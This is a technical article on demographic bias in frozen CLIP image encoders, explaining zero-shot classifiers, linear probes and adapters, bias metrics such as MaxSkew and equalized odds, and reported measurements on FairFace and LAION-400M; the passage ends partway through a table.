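# Demographic bias in frozen CLIP image encoders, and whether small adapters can correct it without losing zero-shot accuracy

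## How classifiers are built on a frozen CLIP encoder

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Both encoders use the same embedding space, where a photograph of a dog is close to the text "a photo of a dog". To use CLIP for a new task, developers often keep the image encoder frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed, and add a small classifier that takes the image embeddings as input.

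CLIP's training data came from the internet, and its embeddings carry associations with gender, race and age. Any classifier built on them can inherit those associations. Researchers have tried to correct this with adapters, which are small trained networks that change an embedding before classification, and with edits that need no training. A correction is useful only if CLIP still performs well on everything else, which depends partly on how the classifier uses the embedding.

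### Contrastive training and the shared space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The text that came with each image was the only supervision, and nobody sorted the images into categories.

Training runs in batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768. The encoders produce N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and the training program compares every image with every text by cosine similarity:

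cos(u, t) = (u · t) / (|u| |t|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Their lengths make no difference. A batch therefore gives an N-by-N table of similarities, in which the N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs and about a billion others belong to mismatched ones. Training pushes the diagonal up and the rest down. If s_ij is the cosine between image i and text j, divided by a learned number τ (the temperature), the loss for image i is

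−log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ]

which is small when image i is much closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. Each text gets the same loss against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Any visible feature that helps to tell one caption from another is useful under this loss, and a person's apparent gender or age is such a feature whenever captions mention it.

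### From an embedding to a label

CLIP's image encoder maps each image to an embedding u with D entries. D is 1,024 for the ResNet-50 encoder (a convolutional network) and 768 for ViT-L/14 (a larger vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches).

A zero-shot classifier needs no training on the task. The developer writes a short text for each class, usually something like "a photo of a [class name]", and the text encoder turns this prompt into a class embedding t_c. The image then gets the class whose prompt is nearest:

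label = the class c with the largest cos(u, t_c)

To get probabilities, the developer divides the cosines by τ and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, used τ = 0.01 for their adapters, which is CLIP's default for zero-shot classification. At that setting, a lead of 0.02 in cosine makes one class about 7.4 times as probable as another, so small differences in direction produce confident predictions.

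Studies of the same task word their prompts differently. To sort celebrity photographs by hair colour, Zhang and Ré used "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair." Pang, Hoang and Zhou (2024), in *Cross-Modality Debiasing*, used the less grammatical "a photo of a blond hair people" and its negation. Zhang and Ré also chose each template by its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately in a labelled validation set, so their zero-shot classifier relied on labels even though it was not trained on them.

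A linear probe drops the prompts and learns its weights from labelled images:

score of class c = w_c · u

The vectors w_c together make up a weight matrix W, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Radford and colleagues describe the zero-shot classifier as a linear classifier too, with weights generated by the text encoder. It therefore has nearly the same form as the linear probe, whose weights are learned from labelled examples. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, their best model reached 76.2% accuracy zero-shot and 85.4% with a linear probe. For the transformer models, they fitted the probe to features from just before the final projection into the shared space, so the two classifiers did not have exactly the same input. The probe is more limited in that it covers only the classes in its training data. Adding a class requires new labels and new weights,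 whereas a zero-shot classifier needs one more prompt.

An adapter keeps the prompts and changes the image embedding instead:

A(u) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · u)

The matrix W₁ shrinks u from D numbers to a smaller number H, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ expands the result back to D. Zhang and Ré put A(u) in the place of u and then compared it with the same class prompts as before. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, mixed the two:

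u′ = α · A(u) + (1 − α) · u

The residual ratio α sets how much of the original embedding u is kept. At α = 0 the result is zero-shot CLIP, and at α = 1 the adapter's output replaces u entirely.

The choice of α affects accuracy. With a ResNet-50 encoder, Gao and colleagues measured 60.46% on ImageNet at α = 0, 61.33% at α = 0.2 and 59.05% at α = 1, so full replacement was worse than no adapter. On DTD, a dataset of close-up textures, accuracy rose from 40.72% at α = 0 to 66.06% at α = 0.6, and full replacement still gave 63.79%. They interpret this to mean that specialised images need more new knowledge, while most of CLIP's existing knowledge is worth keeping for general images. The experiments included no face dataset, so they don't show which pattern faces would follow.

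The demands of the classifiers look like this for a task with two classes and ViT-L/14 embeddings:

| Classifier | Score for class c | Labelled training images | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | cos(u, t_c) | None | 0 |
| Linear probe | w_c · u | Yes, for every class | 1,536 |
| Adapter, H = 128 | cos(A(u), t_c) | Yes | 197,632 |

The probe has 768 parameters per class, which gives 1,536 for two classes and would give 768,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. That is well above the adapter's count, which does not depend on the number of classes. The adapter figure comes from Zhang and Ré, whose adapter for ResNet-50 embeddings has 263,424 parameters, about 1% of the size of an ordinary ResNet-50. Gao and colleagues used a wider middle layer of 256 numbers, a quarter of the embedding's size, and found that wider and narrower layers did worse.

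Both trained methods can work with few labels, but the linear probe loses more accuracy when labels are scarce. Gao and colleagues trained on 1 to 16 images per class across eleven datasets. With one or two images per class, the probe barely reached zero-shot accuracy, and on ImageNet with one image per class, the adapter beat it by 37 percentage points. The formulas give reason to expect this, since the probe has to learn every weight from the examples, while the adapter starts with prompts that already work. The margin probably overstates the adapter's advantage somewhat, because Gao and colleagues searched over α separately for each dataset and reported the best result.

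### One image, three labels

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how far the label depends on what sits on top of the encoder. Suppose the task is hair colour, and the class prompts have these embeddings:

- blond: (1, 0)
- brown: (0.6, 0.8)
- grey: (0, 1)

The image embedding is u = (0.8, 0.6). All four vectors have length 1, so each cosine is a dot product. The cosine for brown is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, higher than for blond (0.80) or grey (0.60), so the zero-shot label is brown.

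Suppose a linear probe has learned the weights (2, −1) for blond, (0.5, 0.5) for brown and (−1, 2) for grey. Its score for blond is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, against 0.7 for brown and 0.4 for grey, so it labels the image blond.

The final example is an adapter whose W₁ has the rows (1, −2) and (−1, 2) and whose W₂ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2.5). (A real adapter would have a narrower middle layer; this one keeps two numbers throughout.) Multiplying u by W₁ gives (−0.4, 0.4), ReLU changes this to (0, 0.4), and multiplying by W₂ gives (0, 1), the same embedding as the grey prompt. The label is grey if this output replaces u, but it is brown again if the output is mixed with u at α = 0.5, which gives (0.4, 0.8).

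| Classifier | Blond | Brown | Grey | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 | Brown |
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Blond |
| Adapter replaces u | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Grey |
| Adapter added, α = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.89 | Brown |

The probe's scores are not cosines, so scores can only be compared within a row. The frozen encoder produced the same embedding u every time. If one of these classifiers makes more mistakes on one group of people than on another, the cause may be the embedding, the prompts or the trained weights, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the others.

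### Why developers leave the encoder alone

The obvious reason to freeze the encoder is to save compute. Radford and colleagues needed 12 days on 256 graphics processors to train their largest vision transformer, and 18 days on 592 for their largest ResNet. Zhang and Ré trained an adapter on stored embeddings in about 30 minutes on a single processor. Retraining an existing CLIP on a new task takes far less compute than training one from scratch, but Gao and colleagues argue that it overfits when there are few examples, because the model has so many parameters, and that it is slow, because every step runs through all the layers.

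Some developers have to keep the encoder frozen because they can't access its weights. Zhang and Ré note that a company may offer a model only through an online interface that returns embeddings or predictions. All the classifiers above work without access to the weights, since they need only u and, for two of them, the prompt embeddings.

Freezing the encoder also makes it reusable. A photo service can embed its images once and run many classifiers on the stored vectors, and it can remove an add-on that works badly. *LAS-CLIP* (Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) presents this reversibility as an advantage of its adapter, which directs CLIP towards one region of an image. The adapter sits inside the encoder's attention layers instead of acting on u, but it leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so the model reverts to ordinary CLIP whenever the user supplies no region. Fine-tuning changes the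 weights themselves, so it can't be removed in this way, and Pang and colleagues note that earlier studies found it often made CLIP less robust on images unlike those in the new training set.

Zhang and Ré acknowledge that an adapter can rearrange the information in the embedding u but cannot recover what the frozen encoder left out. If u lacks the information needed to classify some group correctly, only further training of the encoder can help.

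### The encoders in use in 2026

The original CLIP is now an old model, but its design has lasted. *When Does Sharing Work?* (November 2026), which extends a newer encoder to video and audio, still describes training paired image and text encoders contrastively as the dominant approach to transferable visual representations.

SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) is a newer encoder from Google DeepMind, released openly in four sizes, from 86 million to 1 billion parameters. Its loss treats every pairing of image and text in a batch as a separate match-or-no-match decision, whereas CLIP's compares the texts in the batch to find the one that belongs to an image. The training recipe also adds captioning and other auxiliary tasks. At a comparable size and the same image resolution (ViT-B/16, 224 pixels), Tschannen and colleagues report 78.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for SigLIP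 2 and 68.3% for the original CLIP. They also filtered the training data to reduce skewed representation of sensitive attributes and skewed associations with them, which CLIP's makers did not do in this form in 2021.

Other members of the family include OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, EVA-CLIP and DFN, which stay fairly close to CLIP's recipe, and Meta's Perception Encoder. *Perception Encoder* (2025) found that the best embeddings for many tasks are in the network's intermediate layers, not at its output, so a developer who freezes that encoder still has to decide which layer's embeddings to use.

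Many multimodal language models, which are chatbots that accept images, also use these encoders. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such models from 70 vision encoders and three language models, and kept the vision encoder frozen throughout.

Gao and colleagues, Zhang and Ré, and Pang and colleagues all ran their adapter experiments on the 2021 CLIP. Zhang and Ré also tested two versions of CLOOB, a similar image-text model, and two of GPT-Neo, a text-only language model. The formulas also apply to SigLIP 2, which puts images and texts into one space as CLIP does, but I am less confident that the numerical results do.

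### The datasets

Six datasets come up again and again in work on this question.

- FairFace: 108,501 cropped faces from Flickr, which Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, gathered with an eye to balance across seven race groups and labelled for race, gender and age.
- UTKFace: cropped faces with age, gender and race labels, one of the standard benchmarks for face-attribute classifiers according to *FineFACE* (2024).
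- CelebA: about 202,000 celebrity faces with 40 labels each, including hair colour, eyeglasses, smiling and gender, but not race.
- FACET: photographs of whole people, with labels for their occupation or activity and for how annotators perceived them.
- PATA: photographs of people in scenes, for testing which descriptions a model associates with which groups.
- ImageNet: photographs of general objects and animals in 1,000 classes, useful for checking whether a fairness correction has damaged everything else.

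The demographic labels record how people look to someone else. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled the faces in FairFace, a model trained on their answers labelled them again, and the curators rechecked the faces where the two disagreed. Radford and colleagues used FairFace's two gender and seven race categories to compare CLIP with earlier work, but said they did not endorse such reductive categories and that the dataset still omits large demographic groups.

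CelebA is popular for testing because of a different weakness. Its usual training set contains 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, so a classifier can score well on average while missing most of the blond men.

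## What demographic bias means and how it is measured

Papers on CLIP use "bias" for three problems. The first is unequal error rates, where a classifier makes more mistakes on one group than on another, such as missing most of the blond men in CelebA. The second is attribute leakage, where an embedding reveals a person's gender, race or age. The third is skewed association, where a text that has nothing to do with gender, such as "a photo of an honest person", matches many more men than women. Leakage depends on the embeddings, association also depends on the texts, and error rates depend on the finished classifier. A method can improve one of these and make another worse, so it matters which one a paper measures when it reports less bias.

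### Attribute leakage

Researchers measure leakage by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from frozen embeddings, then testing it on other images. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained five such attribute classifiers (a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and three neural networks) and reported the best score. Their score was the AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Leakage is zero when the embeddings u have the same distribution in every group g:

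p(u | g) = p(u)

A high score proves that the embedding contains the information, but a low score doesn't rule it out, because a different classifier might still find it. The score also depends on the dataset. If most of the men in a set of photographs wear ties, a classifier can use an embedding that records ties to predict gender, but this may work much less well on beach photographs.

### Skewed association between texts and groups

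The usual measure comes from research on search rankings, and Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, applied it to CLIP. They rank all the images by their cosine similarity to a text t and look at the top k. For each group,

Skew_g(t) = ln( share of g in the top k / share of g in the whole set )

MaxSkew takes the largest of these values for each text and averages over the texts:

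MaxSkew = mean over t of [ max over g of Skew_g(t) ]

Suppose a photo set is half men and half women, but 70 of the top 100 matches for "doctor" are men. The skew for men is ln(0.7/0.5), about 0.34, and the skew for women is ln(0.3/0.5), about −0.51. MaxSkew is the highest skew across the groups, here 0.34. Some papers also report MinSkew, the lowest, here −0.51.

Papers compute skew in several ways, and their figures are often not comparable. *DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023), which trains an adapter to remove protected attributes, reports one version that counts every image with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 as a match, however many there are. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes the absolute value of each log ratio, so the doctor example would score 0.51 instead of 0.34. Berg and colleagues' formula compares a group's share of the top k images with a desired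 share, which may be an even split even if the dataset is uneven. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) uses the name "Max Skew" for a different measure, the relative difference between two groups' average similarity to a caption.

The maximum possible MaxSkew also depends on the number and relative sizes of the groups. It is ln 2 (0.69) for two equal groups and ln 7 (1.95) for seven, so a race score of 0.6 and a gender score of 0.6 don't represent the same degree of skew. MaxSkew also barely rises when a small group is excluded. If a group makes up 5% of the set and none of the top 100, everyone else's share rises only from 95% to 100%, a skew of 0.05.

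Berg and colleagues also use NDKL, which compares the mix of groups with the desired mix at every depth of the ranking and gives the top places more weight. NDKL does not require choosing a single k, but it is never negative, so it cannot show which group the ranking favours. Other studies compare cosine similarities without ranking the images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes one that tests whether an image is closer to "a photo of a person" than to prompts that name a demographic group.

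### Unequal error rates

Let y be a person's true class and ŷ the class that the classifier predicts. For a class c and two groups, the common measures are:

- demographic parity gap = | P(ŷ = c | women) − P(ŷ = c | men) |
- equal opportunity gap = | P(ŷ = c | y = c, women) − P(ŷ = c | y = c, men) |
- worst-group accuracy = the lowest value of P(ŷ = c | y = c, g) over all classes c and groups g

The parity gap does not use the true class, so it measures the association between a classifier's predictions and demographic group. *You Never Know* (2024) notes that a MaxSkew of zero amounts to demographic parity if the reference is each group's share of the dataset. In a set of 500 men and 500 women, the top 100 results of the doctor search include 14% of the men and 6% of the women, a parity gap of 8 points. If the set were ten times as large and the top 100 had the same gender split, the gap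 would be 0.8 points but the skew would still be 0.34.

The equal opportunity gap and worst-group accuracy depend on the true class. Suppose a dataset has 500 women and 500 men, and 100 people in each group are blond. A classifier labels 100 women and 100 men as blond, but only 90 of those women and 40 of those men are blond. It therefore identifies 90% of the blond women and 40% of the blond men, an equal opportunity gap of 50 percentage points.

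| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled blond | 20% | 20% |
| Blond people recognised | 90% | 40% |
| Others wrongly labelled blond | 2.5% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 96% | 76% |

The parity gap is zero, but the opportunity gap is 50 points. The classifier labels about 86% of the 1,000 people correctly, but its worst-group accuracy is only 40%, for blond men.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects to demographic parity partly because a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. The paper adds that this can happen unintentionally when one group has little training data. Blond men in CelebA are such a group. The paper's alternative, equalized odds, requires the groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of real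 members of the class that the classifier recognises) and the same false positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly puts in the class). Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates.

A correction can shrink the opportunity gap by lowering the recognition rate for the group the model recognizes better. If the rate for blond women fell to 40%, the same as for blond men, the gap would vanish with no improvement for blond men. Worst-group accuracy would stay at 40%, so it is worth reporting alongside the gap.

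Studies with many classes also need a way to combine the gaps. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, report both the average gap across classes and the largest gap in any class. For one CLIP model on FACET, the average gender gap is 8.9 points and the largest is 49.8. For retrieval, *From Global to Local* (2025) reports how often CLIP finds an image's correct caption in each group, separately from MaxSkew.

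### When the measures disagree

Leakage is a risk, and whether it does harm depends on the classifier trained on the embeddings. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for hair colour and one for gender, and a hair classifier gives the gender coordinate a weight of zero. Leakage is complete, but changing the gender coordinate never changes the label. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between encoding an attribute and using it. Error rates may still differ by gender, for instance if the hair coordinate is less accurate for men. Another developer might also use the same embeddings to train a classifier that gives gender a large weight.

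MaxSkew can score a correct result as biased when the query names a gender. The text "a photo of a woman" should return women, but in a balanced set a perfect result has a skew of 0.69, the maximum. Seth and colleagues define a fair encoder as one whose skew is close to zero for all texts. Taken literally, that definition would make this correct result unfair, though their tests use selected captions, such as "photo of a smart engineer". Berg and colleagues restrict the measure to neutral queries and accept that men will be over-represented among the results for "19th century dockworker". *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) also applies MaxSkew and NDKL only to neutral queries. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar rule for image generators, balancing neutral prompts and leaving alone those that name a gender. Berg and colleagues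 acknowledge that deciding which texts are neutral is a normative choice.

Parity is a doubtful goal when a class is more common in one group. Suppose 200 of the 500 women and 50 of the 500 men are blond. A perfect classifier labels 40% of the women and 10% of the men as blond, so its parity gap is 30 points and its opportunity gap is zero. Women make up 80% of the blond people, so a search that returned a random sample of them would have a skew of about ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, even though every result was correct. Hardt and colleagues' other objection to demographic parity was that it rules out the perfect classifier in such cases.

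### Why parity and equal error rates conflict

The classifier could remove the parity gap in this example by labelling 125 people in each group as blond. Even with the best possible selection, it would miss 75 blond women and wrongly label 75 men who are not blond. The error rate would be 15% in each group. The classifier would correctly label 62.5% of the blond women and all of the blond men, so the opportunity gap would rise from zero to 37.5 points.

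Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no classifier can avoid this cost. If a share r of a group belongs to the class and the classifier puts a share q of the group in it, the classifier must be wrong about at least |q − r| of the group. Parity means that q is the same for both groups, so

error for women + error for men ≥ |q − r_women| + |q − r_men| ≥ |r_women − r_men|

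In the example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The best choice above gives that minimum total. The errors need not be split evenly between the groups. If the classifier labelled 200 people in each group as blond, it could be right about every woman and wrong about 150 of the men.

The conflict with equalized odds follows from a similar calculation. The share of a group that the classifier puts in the class is

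q = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both rates are equal across groups, subtracting one group's q from the other's gives

parity gap = |TPR − FPR| × |r_women − r_men|

This gap is zero only if the true rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier is no better than chance. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the gap in the example would be 25.5 points. When the true rates differ, a classifier that is better than chance can satisfy both equal opportunity and parity only if its false positive rates differ between the groups. If it recognised 90% of the blond people in each group and made no false positives among women, parity would require it to label 30% of the men who are not blond as blond.

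Calibration can also conflict with equalized odds. It requires, for example, that about 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 70% belong to the class. Zhao and Gordon cite earlier proofs that an imperfect classifier cannot meet both criteria when the share of people who belong to the class differs between groups. A developer therefore has to choose a criterion that suits the use. Equal error rates seem the better target for labelling hair colour, which has a right answer. Parity is the more natural goal for an image search on "a smart person", because there is no right answer to count errors against.

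### Does a fair encoder have to hide the attribute?

Seth and colleagues assume that an encoder is fair if nobody can tell the groups apart from its embeddings. If the embeddings have the same distribution in every group, so does the output of any classifier that uses only those embeddings. Every such classifier therefore satisfies demographic parity, including those not yet built. That is attractive for a frozen encoder because its maker cannot check each later use. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that such an encoder would also protect against a malicious user who wants to discriminate and does not care about accuracy.

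However, the guarantee covers parity, not equal error rates. Petersen and colleagues conclude that hiding the attribute is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for fairness in medical imaging, and the hair examples show why the same is true for equal error rates here.

Equal error rates don't require hiding gender, because a perfect classifier makes no errors for either group even if its output reveals gender. Suppose 200 of 500 women and 50 of 500 men are blond. Someone who sees only the correct hair labels can guess "woman" for every blond person and "man" for everyone else, and be right about 650 of the 1,000 people. Petersen and colleagues found in a simulation that such guesses become more accurate as the number of labels grows. An encoder that supports many accurate classifiers will therefore leak some information about group membership when the groups' true label rates differ.

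To see why hiding it is insufficient, go back to the case with 100 blond people in each group and replace the embedding with a single number, 1 for people the classifier labels blond and 0 for the rest. A fifth of each group gets a 1, so the number reveals nothing about gender, but the opportunity gap is still 50 points. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, argue that zero leakage does bring equalized odds when classes and groups are balanced. Balance alone does not secure this, since the same construction works if half of each group is blond. What does secure it is an embedding that hides the attribute within each class:

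p(u | y, g) = p(u | y)

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of hiding on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To make the true rates differ more, they removed half of the positive examples from one group. On the tabular benchmark Dutch, the results were:

| Embedding | Leakage (AUROC) | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
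| Attribute hidden overall | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Attribute hidden within each class | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

Hiding the attribute overall nearly removed the parity gap but made the equalized odds gap about six times as large. Results on the other datasets were mixed. The equalized odds gap grew on four of the five tabular datasets, but it shrank on the fifth and on both X-ray tasks, where it fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and from 0.09 to 0.05. The X-ray embeddings still leaked the attribute after correction, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 for predicting it, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes also came from incomplete removal, and recommend reducing leakage that is unnecessary for the task without aiming for zero. None of these experiments used CLIP, but the X-ray results give some reason to consider partial removal for images.

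Hiding the attribute within each class requires knowing the classes, which is a practical drawback for CLIP. Lechner and colleagues proved that if labels correlate with group membership, no fixed embedding can both allow accurate classifiers for two different tasks and guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both. They also proved that no fixed embedding can guarantee parity for every population unless its classifiers give everyone the same label. These results rule out general guarantees, but a particular correction may still help on a particular task. *Fair Representation* (2021) defends the general approach by noting that the conflict comes from the fairness criteria themselves, and that an embedding can satisfy seven of them at once when true rates are equal.

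*Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition* (2021) calls full independence unattainable in practice for high-dimensional embeddings.

### What the labels and images can show

All these measures depend on the annotators' labels for who belongs to which group. Seth and colleagues restrict their work to "visually discernible" attributes and give each image one gender label, male or female. Lian and colleagues state that their labels do not correspond to anyone's self-identification. A low leakage score therefore means a classifier could not reproduce the annotators' judgements. Non-binary people are also either missing from the results or in the wrong group.

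Wrong labels can also make a gap look smaller. If annotators swapped the gender of a random tenth of the blond people in the first hair example, the recorded recognition rates would be 85% and 45%, a gap of 40 points instead of 50. Real annotators do not err at random. If they tend to mistake long-haired men for women, the measured gap could be larger or smaller than the true one.

A cropped face contains no evidence that someone is a doctor or a criminal, so there is no correct label and no error rate to compute. Seth and colleagues argue that any association between FairFace images and such captions is "incidental at best". In response, they built PATA, which pairs 4,934 photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene with captions written to fit each scene. An advantage of crops is that they contain little apart from the face that could explain a skewed ranking. Full scenes contain objects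 and backgrounds that may differ between the men's and women's photographs. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that such features distort the measurements. Slightly blurring the backgrounds left only one of a SigLIP model's original top ten images for "A photo of an unkind person" in the top ten. Changing the backgrounds also changed how CLIP models ranked against each other on MaxSkew.

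The wording of the classes can affect the measured bias as much as the images do. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) gave CLIP a list of classes that combined race and gender labels with crime-related and non-human ones. CLIP put 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 in a crime-related or non-human class. Adding the class "child" reduced this to 14.7% without changing the encoder. Berg and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller CLIP model and their own prompt template, and the model put 0.2% of Black people in the non-human classes, compared with 14.4% in the original test. Neither figure describes CLIP in general, and the cause of the difference is unclear because the model changed and the prompts may have too.

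The threshold for keeping a label can also affect the measured bias. Agarwal and colleagues also labelled photographs of members of the US Congress with occupations. When they kept only labels with a probability above 4%, the top labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Some measures are unstable even without a threshold. Berg and colleagues tried WEAT, a test from language research that compares average cosine similarities, and found that small changes in wording could reverse the sign of the result. They found MaxSkew and NDKL more consistent.

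Most studies test one attribute at a time, which can miss unfairness to people who belong to two groups at once. If a classifier recognises 90% of young women and older men but only 50% of older women and young men, and the four groups are the same size, the rate is 70% for each gender and each age group, so testing either attribute alone shows no gap. Lian and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and test combinations of gender with age or skin tone. Combining attributes leaves fewer images in each group. Seth and colleagues sort FairFace's 10,954 validation images into two genders, seven races and four age bands, which makes 56 combinations with an average of about 196 images each. At that size, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

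## How bias enters the encoder and reaches zero-shot classifiers

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021), OpenAI's paper introducing CLIP, compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe at predicting FairFace's gender and race labels. Both classifiers predicted gender correctly for more than 95% of both white and non-white faces. The probe was far more accurate than the zero-shot classifier at predicting race for white faces. Both used the same image encoder, so the embeddings contained information about race that zero-shot prompting did not use.

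CLIP classified gender with high accuracy but still made offensive mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues had zero-shot CLIP (with the large ViT-L/14 encoder) sort about 10,000 FairFace images into 21 classes. Fourteen classes combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan") and three were crime-related ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person"). The table gives the percentage of each group that CLIP put in the non-human and crime-related classes.

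| Group | Non-human | Crime-related |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 |

CLIP gave non-human labels to 4.9% of all images, and Black people had by far the highest rate. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women, and most often to white and Indian people. An image gets a crime label only if that label is closer to the image than every race and gender prompt, and the prompts for white people matched many white faces poorly, which may explain the high rate for white people.

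When Berg and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller encoder, the non-human rate for Black people was only 0.2%. Encoder size is probably not the main reason for the difference. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, ran a similar test on a small and a large OpenAI encoder, and the share of FairFace images given non-human labels rounded to 0% for each. Their prompts and classes also differed from OpenAI's, so wording is the likelier explanation, though nobody has varied these factors one at a time to check.

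*Mind the Gap* (2022) gives a reason such rates are so unstable. CLIP's image and text embeddings form two separate clusters. Moving them slightly further apart, from a distance of 0.82 to 0.97, made offensive labels rarer for every race and lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Too small a distance produced more crime-related labels, and too large a distance produced more non-human ones. The shift used only the gap between the clusters as measured on another image set, and no information about the people in the photographs.

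### From captions to embeddings

The mathematics of contrastive losses shows how strongly a skew in the captions can affect the embeddings. If training reached the minimum of the loss, the score of image i with text t (their cosine divided by the temperature τ) would be

s(i, t) = ln [ p(t | i) / p(t) ] + constant

where p(t | i) is how often the text accompanies images like i, and p(t) is how often it appears overall. Take two images that are alike except that one shows a woman and the other a man. Subtracting their scores gives

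s(woman, t) − s(man, t) = ln [ p(t | woman) / p(t | man) ]

Suppose "nurse" appears in captions four times as often for images like the woman's as for images like the man's. The scores then differ by ln 4, about 1.39, which at a temperature of τ = 0.01 corresponds to a cosine difference of only 0.014.

A cosine difference of 0.014 can be enough to change a zero-shot label. If the woman's image has a cosine of 0.255 with the "nurse" prompt and 0.250 with "doctor", the classifier labels her a nurse. If the man's image has a cosine of 0.241 with "nurse" and the same 0.250 with "doctor", the classifier labels him a doctor, even if both are nurses.

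Gender makes the most difference when the rest of the image is ambiguous, as in a cropped face. If a badge in the photograph reads "nurse", captions are likely to include that word for either gender, so the ratio is close to 1. Real encoders only approximate the formula, because they must fit every text into a few hundred numbers and so give related words similar embeddings. A word that seldom appears with people can pick up a gender association from words with similar embeddings.

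### Counting people in LAION-400M

OpenAI kept the original CLIP's training data private, so outsiders cannot examine its captions. Researchers have trained several open reproductions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, labels the people in all 376 million pairs that were still online when the team downloaded the dataset.

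A detection model first drew 277 million boxes around people. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, where gender was no longer recognisable, and kept 200 million boxes in 108 million images. Three multimodal language models then labelled the gender of people in a sample of 3 million boxes. The team chose 100,000 of these, mostly cases where all three models agreed, to train a faster classifier that labelled the rest. They drew a separate sample for race using words in the captions, such as country names, and kept only unanimous labels.

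The gender classifier agreed with the labels in its own test set 97.2% of the time, and the race classifier 87.4%. Two people also checked 648 images. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 between these people and the race classifier, and 0.65 between the two people. The race labels are thus about as inconsistent as human judgements of appearance.

Men account for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. White people account for about 28% of the boxes, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier marked more than half of the boxes as unclear for race.

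To study associations with crime, Girrbach and colleagues selected images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the dataset.

| Group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
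| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

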